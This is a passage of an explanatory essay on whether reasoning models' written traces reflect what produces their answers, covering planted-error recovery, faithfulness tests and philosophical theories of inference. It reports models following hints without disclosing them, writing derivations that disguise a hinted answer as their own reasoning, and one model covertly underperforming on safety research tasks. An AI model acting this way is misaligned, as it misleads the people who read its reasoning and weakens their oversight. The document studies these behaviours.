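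In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found many recoveries that the trace did not explain. They planted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in school-level problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, small DeepSeek-R1 models ended their traces with a wrong result and then gave the right final answer, while they openly corrected the slip in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder problems. Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. They still saw silent recoveries when they used unpublished problems and when they hid the question, which counts against the models having memorised the answers or solved the problem again. Even though the final answer is right, a reader who relied on one of these traces would be relying on a false argument.

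How well a model recovers from planted errors doesn't reliably predict how well it recovers from natural ones. Without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong result in 17.5% of its traces on GSM8K, and it went on to give the right final answer in only about a ninth of those traces. Planted errors are usually in problems that the model could otherwise solve, whereas a natural error often indicates that the problem is too hard for it.

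Models can also recognise bad reasoning and still follow it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models correctly judged a passage about a different question to be unhelpful. When the researchers inserted such passages into the models' own traces, however, the models tended to continue them, and their accuracy fell sharply. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models could monitor their reasoning but not control it. Short passages of this kind distracted larger models more easily than smaller ones. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably when the passage contained a wrong solution, but the models still did worse than when they started from scratch.

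Newer models may tend to correct mistakes even when told not to. Ikram and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 pupils' flawed work and told it to continue without fixing any mistakes. It gave the correct answer 70.4% of the time and the pupil's answer 21.6% of the time.

After detecting that a solution is wrong, a model still has to locate the error. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) argues that reflection is useful mainly because it can locate the first invalid step. Suppose a solution has ten steps with three options at each, which makes 59,049 possible traces. Rejecting one failed trace leaves 59,048. Finding that the first four steps were sound and the fifth was wrong leaves two options for the fifth step and three for each of the five after it, or 486 ways to continue. If the model restarts after the invalid step, it may get stuck in a loop.

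### Behaviours that go with right answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether reasoning models show more of the behaviours that accompany right answers. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated:

lift = share of right answers with the behaviour − share without it

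The table gives the range of frequencies across six benchmarks and the lift for models that work only with text, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | Similar | Similar | +79.6 |

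The behaviours that were far more common in reasoning models had little or negative lift. But lift doesn't show what a behaviour causes. A model may express uncertainty because the question is hard, and it can correct itself only if it has made a mistake. When the researchers compared eight traces from one reasoning model on the same question, expressing uncertainty had a lift of only 1 point, while self-correction had a lift of 27. Among traces with a detected failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to end in the right answer. These results support giving a model credit for correcting itself, even if it gets none for expressing uncertainty.

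The figure for fitting confidence is probably inflated because GPT-4o had the right answer when it judged whether a model's confidence suited its reasoning, and critics with the answer tend to rely on it. The study's recovery rate, the share of right answers among traces with a failure, can include traces without any self-correction because "lucky guess" is one of the listed failures. Trace 2 would count as a recovery, although the model never corrects either rate.

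A prompt can include explicit instructions for self-correction. The psychologist Ann Brown described people regulating their thinking by planning, monitoring and evaluating. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) turned this cycle into instructions for a model to set out a strategy, track its intermediate results and check the answer against the plan. Human evaluators compared 580 pairs of responses from Qwen-3-8B. When the model made an error, it then improved its answer 50.0% of the time with these prompts, 25.0% with ordinary step-by-step prompts, and 16.3% across all comparison prompts combined.

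The percentages work out to about 12 of 24 errors with the new prompts and 7 of 43 with the others, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Qwen scored 91.7% on GSM8K with or without the new prompts, while the score of Llama-3-8B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 80.7% to 69.6% with them. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the extra structure distracted it from the mathematics. The evaluators preferred the new responses for self-awareness 84% of the time, but a response with a section for monitoring will look more self-aware whether or not the monitoring finds anything.

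### When to stop checking

The formula for final accuracy also shows when more checking helps. It helps if the repairs outnumber the breaks:

(1 − first accuracy) × repair > first accuracy × break

Suppose that when a model checks its answers, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong. If its first answers are right 80% of the time, it gains 6 percentage points and loses 4, so accuracy rises by 2 points. If its first answers are right 90% of the time, it gains 3 points and loses 4.5, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points.

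Li, Yang and Ettinger's results fit this pattern. In a follow-up with ten candidate answers per question, some of them deliberately wrong, reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. Li and colleagues recommend sampling several answers and reflecting only if these disagree. Yet Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Cutting reflections short after a plausible answer had appeared reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9 points, a loss that may be acceptable for homework but not for drug doses.

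Sometimes checking cannot settle a question. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, hid essential parts of the images in visual problems. The models rightly expressed more doubt, both about what they saw and about their reasoning, but they seldom acted on it by declining to answer. Dewey's suspended judgment would have been the right response.

An evaluator could reward useful doubt without rewarding length by testing the model on pairs of traces that differ only in a planted error. The score would be the share of faulty traces that the model openly corrects minus the share of sound traces that it spoils. A model that corrects 60% and spoils 10% would score 0.5, however much it writes. A model that changes every trace would score 0 or less. The evaluator could also give credit for checks that confirm an answer, but only once per claim and only if the check could have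 exposed a mistake. The volume check missing from Trace 4 would get credit the first time but not when repeated.

*THINK-Bench*'s efficiency score divides the number of tokens a model uses before its first correct answer by the total it uses. A model that reaches the answer after 900 tokens and stops at 1,000 scores 0.9, while one that reaches it after 100 and stops at 200 scores 0.5, although both use 100 tokens for checking. The score also gives no credit for a check that might have found an error but didn't.

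Rewarding a model for how much reflection improves its answers could favour weak first attempts, because they leave more room for improvement. A model that goes from 60% to 75% accuracy would receive a larger reward than one that goes from 90% to 92%. *Confident First, Reflective Second* warns of this effect and reports first-answer accuracy separately.

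## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

When small models silently recovered from a planted error, they gave a different answer from the one their written argument led to, so something other than the text must have produced that answer. A trace is faithful if it accurately represents what produced the answer, whether or not the reasoning is valid. For example, if a model misread the tap question and wrote down exactly the mistaken reasoning it used, its trace would be faithful even though it contained false steps.

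Researchers test for faithfulness by asking narrower questions.

- Necessity: does the answer change when someone removes or alters a step?
- Sufficiency: do the written steps lead to the answer by themselves?
- Disclosure: does the trace mention what influenced the answer?

Suppose a model remembers "2 hours" from a textbook and then writes Trace 1. The steps are sufficient as an argument, since a reader could work out the answer from them. But removing a step would not change the model's answer, and the trace never mentions the textbook.

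*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four criteria for a faithful trace. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must come from those steps and not from a hidden motive, the trace must include every critical cause (though not every internal operation), and the reasoning must be sound. The last criterion fits badly with the others, because a trace that accurately recorded a bad inference would fail it. Philosophers ask a similar question about people when they study the basing relation, which links a belief to the reasons for which someone actually holds it.

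### Influences that a trace leaves out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In the same year Lanham and colleagues tested whether models needed their written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, or replacing it with dots. The answers often stayed the same. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that the evidence of unfaithfulness was strongest for larger models.

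*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge the hints they use. In cases where they had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a related case in which researchers could examine a model's internal activity. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that passed through 0.8 and ended at 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

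Newer models still do this, though much depends on how hard the hint is to use. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on difficult science questions, using 60 that each model could already answer. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of modular arithmetic, that the model had to work out to find the wrong answer. They measured:

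unfaithfulness = share of questions where the model silently follows the hint − share where it picks that option with no hint

If a model follows the hint without mentioning it on 20 of 60 questions, and picks the same option on 3 of 60 when no hint is given, the result is 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28. With simple hints, results ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's result fell to 0.05, and most models' results were close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always mentioned them.

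The explanation Emmons and colleagues proposed in 2025, after tests on Google's Gemini models, is that a model has to write out any computation too long for one run through its network, which lets a reader see it. Models may instead be less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly, and the experiment can't rule this out. Models were also more open than the theory requires. When they could have decoded a hint without writing anything, they followed it silently no more than 30% of the time. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their traces.

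They also followed one model family, OLMo-3, through its training. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trains a model on preferences between responses, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it was more likely to write a derivation that led to the hinted answer and present it as its own reasoning. A reader would learn more from the earlier model's written steps, even though that model followed hints more often.

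Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. At least 80% of the traces they examined counted as unfaithful under the hint test. When they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, so the text had mattered even though it left out the hint. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly by changing what the model writes in the trace.

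These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because a written derivation can be necessary for reaching a hinted answer without disclosing that the hint influenced the model.

Their other test is less persuasive. They sampled many traces per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For a small Gemma model and a hint from a "Stanford professor", the rate reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time, and a user normally reads only one trace. With hints in tags or visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

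A model can also fail to disclose how hard it tried. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research.

A hint's hidden influence can sometimes be detected before the trace begins. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers predicted from a model's internal activity, before it had written anything, whether it would use a hint. They were as accurate as a language model that read the whole trace.

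### Altering a step

Hint tests change the prompt without editing the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead changes one step of the trace, deletes everything after it, and makes the model continue from there. A test could also show the model the complete altered trace in a new prompt and ask for an answer, but the model could then solve the question again from scratch.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B and only questions that it had first answered correctly in several steps.

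| Benchmark | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answers after a false step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Only GSM8K had altered numbers and operators, so a follow-up separated the effect of the kind of error from that of difficulty. False statements in words changed 6.5% of GSM8K answers, while altered numbers changed 64.5% of answers to BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems. Difficulty therefore mattered far more than the kind of error. The tap problem resembles GSM8K, so a model like this would probably still answer 2 hours after reading "Tap A gives 30 litres an hour".

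However, an unchanged answer could mean that the model either bypassed the false step or corrected it, and the experiment can't reliably measure how often each happened. Depending on how the researchers worded the instructions to the model that judged the traces, it attributed between 4.0% and 89.2% of right answers to silent bypassing. The number of wrong answers stayed the same.

### The True-Thinking Score

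Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure changes in the model's confidence, which can reveal smaller effects than a changed answer. To score a step:

1. Take the answer the model gives after its full trace.
2. Make an altered version of the step by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. If it has no numbers, delete it.
3. Stop the trace right after the step, add "The final result is", and read off the probability of the original answer. Do this for the original and altered steps.
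4. Repeat the comparison after also altering the numbers in all the earlier steps.

The first comparison tests whether the model needs the step when its earlier reasoning is intact. The second tests whether the step can support the answer when that reasoning is damaged.

necessity effect = P(answer with step intact) − P(answer with step altered), earlier steps intact

sufficiency effect = P(answer with step intact) − P(answer with step altered), earlier steps altered

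True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so a harmful step can score as high as a helpful one.

The step "Together they give 60 litres an hour" in Trace 1 can illustrate the score, using invented probabilities. With the earlier steps intact, the probability of "2 hours" is 0.97, and it drops to 0.91 if 60 is changed to 62. With the two separate rates altered, the probability is 0.80 with the true step and 0.42 with the altered one. The step's score is the average of the two changes, ½ × (0.06 + 0.38) = 0.22. If the model ended with "Check: 2 × 60 = 120", and altering this changed the two probabilities by 0.002 and 0.004, the check would score 0.003. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, so this check would count as decorative.

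On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations. On AIME problems, the steps of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Influential and decorative steps were mixed together, so a reader could not skip to the influential ones.

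Some self-checks were decorative too. In one trace, the model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute", and recalculated to seven decimal places. It got 4.14 again, and every step of the check scored below 0.005.

A check that confirms an answer often has little effect because the model was already confident. Cases in which the researchers damaged the earlier steps but left a correct check in place are more informative. Sometimes the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. The researchers got it to use the check in up to about 51% of these failures by adjusting its internal activity while it processed the check.

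The score can miss a step's influence on later steps, because the model has to answer immediately. The step "Tap A gives 20 litres an hour" may hardly affect an answer given before the trace reaches tap B, although the rest of the solution builds on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues call the score a probe that may not capture every causal path.

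The scoring method identifies steps that a model can do without. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on shortened traces cut its average token count on MATH from 732 to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but about two-thirds of the tokens remained, so the reduction was about one-third.

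### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (March 2026), Basu and Chakraborty applied a simpler test to 16 models, including commercial ones whose internal probabilities are not available. They asked each model to reason step by step, and they divided its response into sentences. They then showed the model the question again with all but one of those sentences and recorded whether its answer changed. To test whether a single sentence was sufficient, they separately showed the model the question with only that sentence.

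reasoning score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Here necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that are each enough to recover the answer on their own. A six-sentence response with two necessary sentences and one sufficient sentence scores 2/6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.28.

The table gives some of their results as percentages, with a dash where the study gives no figure. The sentiment task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative.

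| Model | Necessity, sentiment | Necessity, GSM8K | Necessity, medical questions | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 92.5 | – | 6.7 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 88.7 | 73.2 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 53.7 | 64.6 | 35.8 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 15.7 | 48 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 | – | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 88.7 |
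| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 93.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 | – | 90.9 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models' answers don't depend on their written steps, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks creates this dependence in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Their method doesn't support either conclusion well.

The low figures have an obvious alternative explanation, since every probe includes the question. GPT-5.4 can classify a review that says "very, very slow" as negative whatever sentences accompany it. Its 98.2% sufficiency on sentiment has the same problem, because a single sentence shown with the full review is counted as sufficient for an answer the model would reach from the review alone.

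Some of the high figures may come from faulty recording. When o4-mini saw a review and one sentence, it recovered its earlier answer only 1.6% of the time, although guessing between "positive" and "negative" would succeed about half the time. The software probably often failed to find an answer, which would also make removing steps appear to change the answer. The researchers had already fixed one such problem on a news-sorting task, where correcting how their program read answers cut Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Kimi-K2.5's 3% accuracy on sentiment without written steps may have the same cause.

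OpenAI also hides o4-mini's raw reasoning trace, so the sentences being tested must come from its visible response. The model could generate new hidden reasoning each time it received the question.

### When a removable step is still real reasoning

Even if the written steps perfectly record the model's reasoning, a step that can be removed without changing the answer may still have contributed to it. Suppose a model solves the tap problem by adding the rates, then solves it again using the fraction of the tank that each tap fills in an hour. Deleting any one sentence leaves the other method intact, so the answer is still 2 hours. Every sentence therefore has zero necessity, although the model may have used both methods.

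Basu and Chakraborty try to answer this objection with a calculation, but they read an inequality backwards. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes to a judgment about a film review, which is absurd. The inequality means there are at most 1,000 routes. Two would satisfy it, and the double solution to the tap problem shows that two are enough to make every step removable.

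A model can often reach the answer directly from the question. A capable model may need no written steps for the tap problem, just as an adult can add 20 and 40 without paper. Another of Basu and Chakraborty's experiments supports this reading, because sentences mattered more when each held something that the others did not. When invented reviews contained a single clue, removing a sentence changed 3% to 18% of answers from three models they had classed as decorative. When the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", removing a sentence changed 28% to 35%.

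Models also differ in how much they need to write. Dhoot and colleagues compared models' accuracy on hints when the models wrote out their reasoning and when they didn't. For hints that required multiplying large numbers, writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

A low necessity score therefore shows that the answer did not depend on one single sentence. To find out whether it depended on the whole trace, an evaluator has to remove several steps at once or alter all the routes together. The True-Thinking Score partly does this by damaging the earlier steps.

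### Testing whether the steps suffice

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency as the probability that inserting a trace would turn a wrong answer into a right one. This definition rightly gives a trace no credit for an answer the model would have reached anyway. In practice, though, the paper counts a trace as sufficient whenever it ends in the right answer, so Trace 1 would count even for a model that could answer "2 hours" without writing any steps.

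Their necessity test deals more directly with alternative routes. They remove a step, have a model write several different continuations, and have another model judge whether each works.

necessity of a step = 1 − average score of the alternative continuations

If four of five continuations succeed (score 1) and one fails (score 0), the step's necessity is 0.2. The method then cuts steps whose necessity is below a chosen threshold. On GSM8K, this shortened one model's traces from 8.1 steps to 2.0 while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. But the method uses the known answers, so the rise is weak evidence of how the model would do without them. On AIME, the traces shrank only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. This may be because harder problems need more of their steps, but the method also shortens only traces that reach the right answer, and only 16.7% of the AIME traces did.

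*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) looks for the earliest point at which a model, if stopped, gives the right answer.

redundancy = 1 − (words up to that point ÷ words in the whole trace)

If the first 80 words of a 200-word trace are enough to reach the answer, the trace has a redundancy of 0.6. The paper treats whether the other 120 words were useless as a separate question. They may contain a check that would have caught a mistake, or an explanation that a reader needs. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) likewise gives a trace separate scores for faithfulness and inefficiency.

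A more direct test would make the steps contradict the question. An evaluator could change Trace 1 so that tap B gives 30 litres an hour and both together give 50, then ask for the time. A model that relied on the steps would answer 2.4 hours, and one that relied on the question would answer 2 hours. However, the test only measures which source the model uses, and a good reasoner would point out the conflict.

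### Learning from wrong traces

Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments by their group in which training models on nonsensical traces often didn't hurt their performance, though it should have if the models used the traces' content. The group trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from a standard search algorithm. The algorithm follows fixed rules, so a program could check every step the models wrote. Models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid traces but still found correct paths. The researchers then paired each maze in the training data with a trace from a different maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and dipped only when the training data mixed the two.

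*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, reports that further training with rewards for right answers made solutions more accurate but did not make traces more valid. In question-answering experiments with existing language models, training on incorrect traces paired with right answers gave better results than training on correct traces.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found a milder version of the effect. They trained small language models on traces written by a larger model, including a set in which every trace ended in a wrong answer. On the MATH benchmark, Gemma-2-2B reached 17% accuracy after training on human-written solutions and up to 23% after training on model-written ones. Training on the wrong-answer traces also led to higher accuracy than training on the human solutions.

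This result doesn't show that the content of a trace is irrelevant. Many of the wrong-answer traces contained valid steps, and the model-written text was closer to what the small models would have written themselves. Training on the human solutions worked better after Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase them. On Countdown, a puzzle much like the Game of 24, training on traces with right answers led to accuracies of 34% to 38%, about twice those from traces with wrong answers.

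The swapped-maze result is harder to dismiss, because those traces had nothing to do with the problem. It shows that a model can benefit from writing text whose apparent meaning is irrelevant. But those models were trained on traces that never matched their mazes, so relying on the traces' content would not have helped them. A language model trained on millions of relevant solutions might well use their content.

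### Whether to read traces as thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues argue from such results that people should stop treating traces as thoughts. People usually say "aha" when their understanding suddenly changes, but in the researchers' view, the only change when a model writes it is the extra token. The results show that the word can appear without any other change, but not that it always does, since something in the network made the word likely at that point.

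They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it makes a correct solution more likely. It need not make sense to people. In one of their group's studies, DeepSeek-R1's long, wandering traces worked best for training another model, but people rated them the least understandable. If so, any readable reasoning in a trace might be an accident of training on human text, and might fade with more training on right answers alone.

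*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two. It describes a trace as stored working state, which holds what the model needs for its next cycle. The trace leaves out much of the computation, and the model may use words in it to mean something other than their ordinary meaning.

The meaning of the text does sometimes affect the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, models that gave wrong answers after a false step reused more of that step's distinctive words than models that recovered. The results with complex hints also suggest this, since models that followed the hints usually wrote out a calculation a person could read. Neither result shows that a trace is a complete record of how the model reached its answer. In a well-known example, a model's explanation described adding by carrying digits when the model had used another method.

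Many researchers rely on traces more heavily than this evidence justifies. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. They recommend checking that a trace is faithful before using it as an explanation, while continuing to read traces for signs of misbehaviour.

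### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models carry out intermediate steps without writing words. Instead of generating a token, Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input. CODI trains a model to reach the right answer through hidden steps while matching the internal activity of a version that writes out its reasoning. Both methods avoid having to produce long text.

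Readers can't check what hidden steps disclose, but researchers can still alter them. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one of six hidden steps with zeros and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K math problems, the answer changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models, while on everyday-knowledge questions it mostly changed in under 10%. When they stopped the reasoning early, they could usually read the correct answer to an everyday question within the first few steps, but some arithmetic problems needed all six.

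Hidden steps often directly affected much later ones, whereas each written step mainly affected the next, so an evaluator could not assume that hidden step 3 depended on hidden step 2. The experiments used models with at most about 4 billion parameters. Replacing a hidden state with zeros may also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the information the step held, so a changed answer is weaker evidence that the answer depended on that step than it would be if someone had altered a number in a written step.

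## What makes a step an inference

If changing 60 to 62 in Trace 1 changes a model's answer, the answer depends on that step. But the model may not have inferred the answer from the step, because one thought can cause another without any reasoning. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) describes a depressive who thinks of all the suffering in the world whenever he notices that he is having fun. The second thought depends on the first, but he hasn't inferred from his own fun that other people suffer.

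Boghossian also separates inference from argument. An argument is a set of statements, with some as premises and one as the conclusion. An inference is a movement of thought, such as going from the belief that it rained last night to the new belief that the streets are wet. A trace contains arguments, but the model may or may not have made inferences in writing them. Engineers say "inference" whenever a trained model is run to produce output, but that usage doesn't show that the model makes inferences in Boghossian's sense.

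### Carroll's regress

The depressive seems to lack a belief that connects his two thoughts. This suggests that inferring is just accepting some premises together with a further premise, that they support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed why this can't be right in a short dialogue from 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles tries to get the Tortoise to accept a step from Euclid's geometry:

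- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not yet that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, then points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then he needs E. Months later he is still writing down steps, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one.

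The usual moral is that a thinker who has all the premises still has to draw the conclusion, and adding another premise doesn't change that. In Trace 1, the model never states its warrant, that the rates of taps running together add up. Stating it would make the argument easier to check, but something in the reader or the network would still have to add 20 and 40. Theories of inference try to explain what takes a reader or network from premises to conclusion.

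### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Suppose a pupil works out that the taps deliver 20 and 40 litres an hour but can't see how to use the figures. A friend whispers "2 hours", and she believes it. The rates give her a good reason for this belief, but she bases it on her friend's word. The basing relation connects a belief with the reasons for which someone actually holds it.

In philosophy, a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action, and a motivating reason is one that guides the person. Evaluators who check groundedness and validity test whether a trace gives good normative reasons for its answer. The question of basing is whether the model reached its answer for any of those reasons.

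Boghossian starts from basing, which means that people who infer make the premises their reason for believing the conclusion. Others can then assess whether the belief rests on good or bad reasons. People who infer are also responsible for how well they reasoned. Boghossian uses digestion to show that this responsibility is an additional feature. A person can digest well or badly, but nobody blames them for it, because they don't control it.

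### Three theories of inference

On Boghossian's theory, a thinker who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. His original wording made inferring a matter of judging that the conclusion is true. Wright (2012) raised the worry that people also reason from suppositions they don't accept. Trace 3 is written this way, following up the idea of averaging only to rule it out. Boghossian's later paper also counts moves between suppositions as inferences.

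"Taking" could bring back Carroll's regress. If people reach a taking by inference, that inference needs its own taking, and applying a taking to the case at hand looks like another inference. Boghossian replies that the most basic takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He compares applying them to playing tennis, where a player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left doesn't need to infer anything when it does. In quick everyday inferences, the taking is tacit, like the rules for operating a phone once its owner knows them well.

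Several philosophers think this account of taking demands too much or is wrong about what taking is. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the taking condition can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, and that a theory of inference can do without it. *Inference and the taking condition* proposes that taking is an aspect of believing the premises, not a separate belief. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, suggests that taking is a feeling that the conclusion follows, which he treats as a form of metacognition.

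Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, set out to describe inference as psychologists might study it, leaving aside whether it justifies a belief. They define a "bare inferential transition" as a move from one mental state to another under three conditions:

1. Both states have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. A picture has no such structure, since someone could cut it anywhere and each piece would still show part of the scene.
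2. The mind has a built-in rule, and the structure of the two states fits it. One such rule, modus ponens, leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".
3. No other factor is responsible for the move.

The rule describes how the mind works unless something interferes, such as a blow to the head. It isn't one of the thinker's premises, so Carroll's regress never starts. Inferences of this kind can be fast and unconscious. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, people read a sentence of the form "if P then Q" for 2.5 seconds. The researchers then flashed P for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice, and this made Q come to mind more easily. Flashing Q did not do the same for P. An ordinary association would probably have worked in both directions.

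Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is disposed to endorse the step by thinking "P, therefore Q". A logician who rejected modus ponens in theory would still make bare inferences by modus ponens, but not rich ones.

In Cameron Buckner's 2019 theory, which starts with animals, inference at its simplest is a judgment based on similarity. He regards it as a refined form of association. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain the theory with his example of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, which can kick hard, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who sees one there judges that the situation is like the earlier ones, and acts on that judgment.

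The table applies the theories to three kinds of thinker. The entries on language models in the last two rows follow from the theories' conditions and are not the theorists' own judgments.

| Theory | A person | An animal | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | Infers, even as a child | Does not infer, because it can't choose to do otherwise | Does not infer, because nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning |
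| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Infers, often unconsciously | Infers if it has sentence-like thoughts and built-in logical rules | Infers under the same conditions |
| Buckner | Infers | Infers, as the lioness does | Might infer, if it has mental states and makes flexible judgments of similarity |

Boghossian's denial that animals make inferences is controversial. Kornblith, the critic of reflection, counts the piping plover as a reasoner because it pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Boghossian answers that the plover responds to the content of its mental states, but that this isn't enough for inference, since the depressive does the same. Because he set out to describe the kind of inference for which we hold thinkers responsible, his denial that machines make inferences is partly a matter of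 definition, and it is not a finding about what happens inside a network.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions depend more on such findings. Gottlieb and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that language models have only a limited ability to combine parts systematically, and that they don't apply rules with slots that anything of the right kind can fill. The models studied were much weaker than today's. But even sentence-like states would not be enough, because their structure has to cause the step from one to the next. In an example from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a person has eaten a banana for breakfast every day for so long that the thought of eating the next one automatically brings up the thought of eating something yellow. The first thought supports the second, but the person gets there by habit. A model could likewise get from 20 and 40 to 60 because the three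 numbers often appear together in its training text.

### An argument that language models do not think

If inferring is a kind of thinking, it matters whether models can think at all. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that they can't:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

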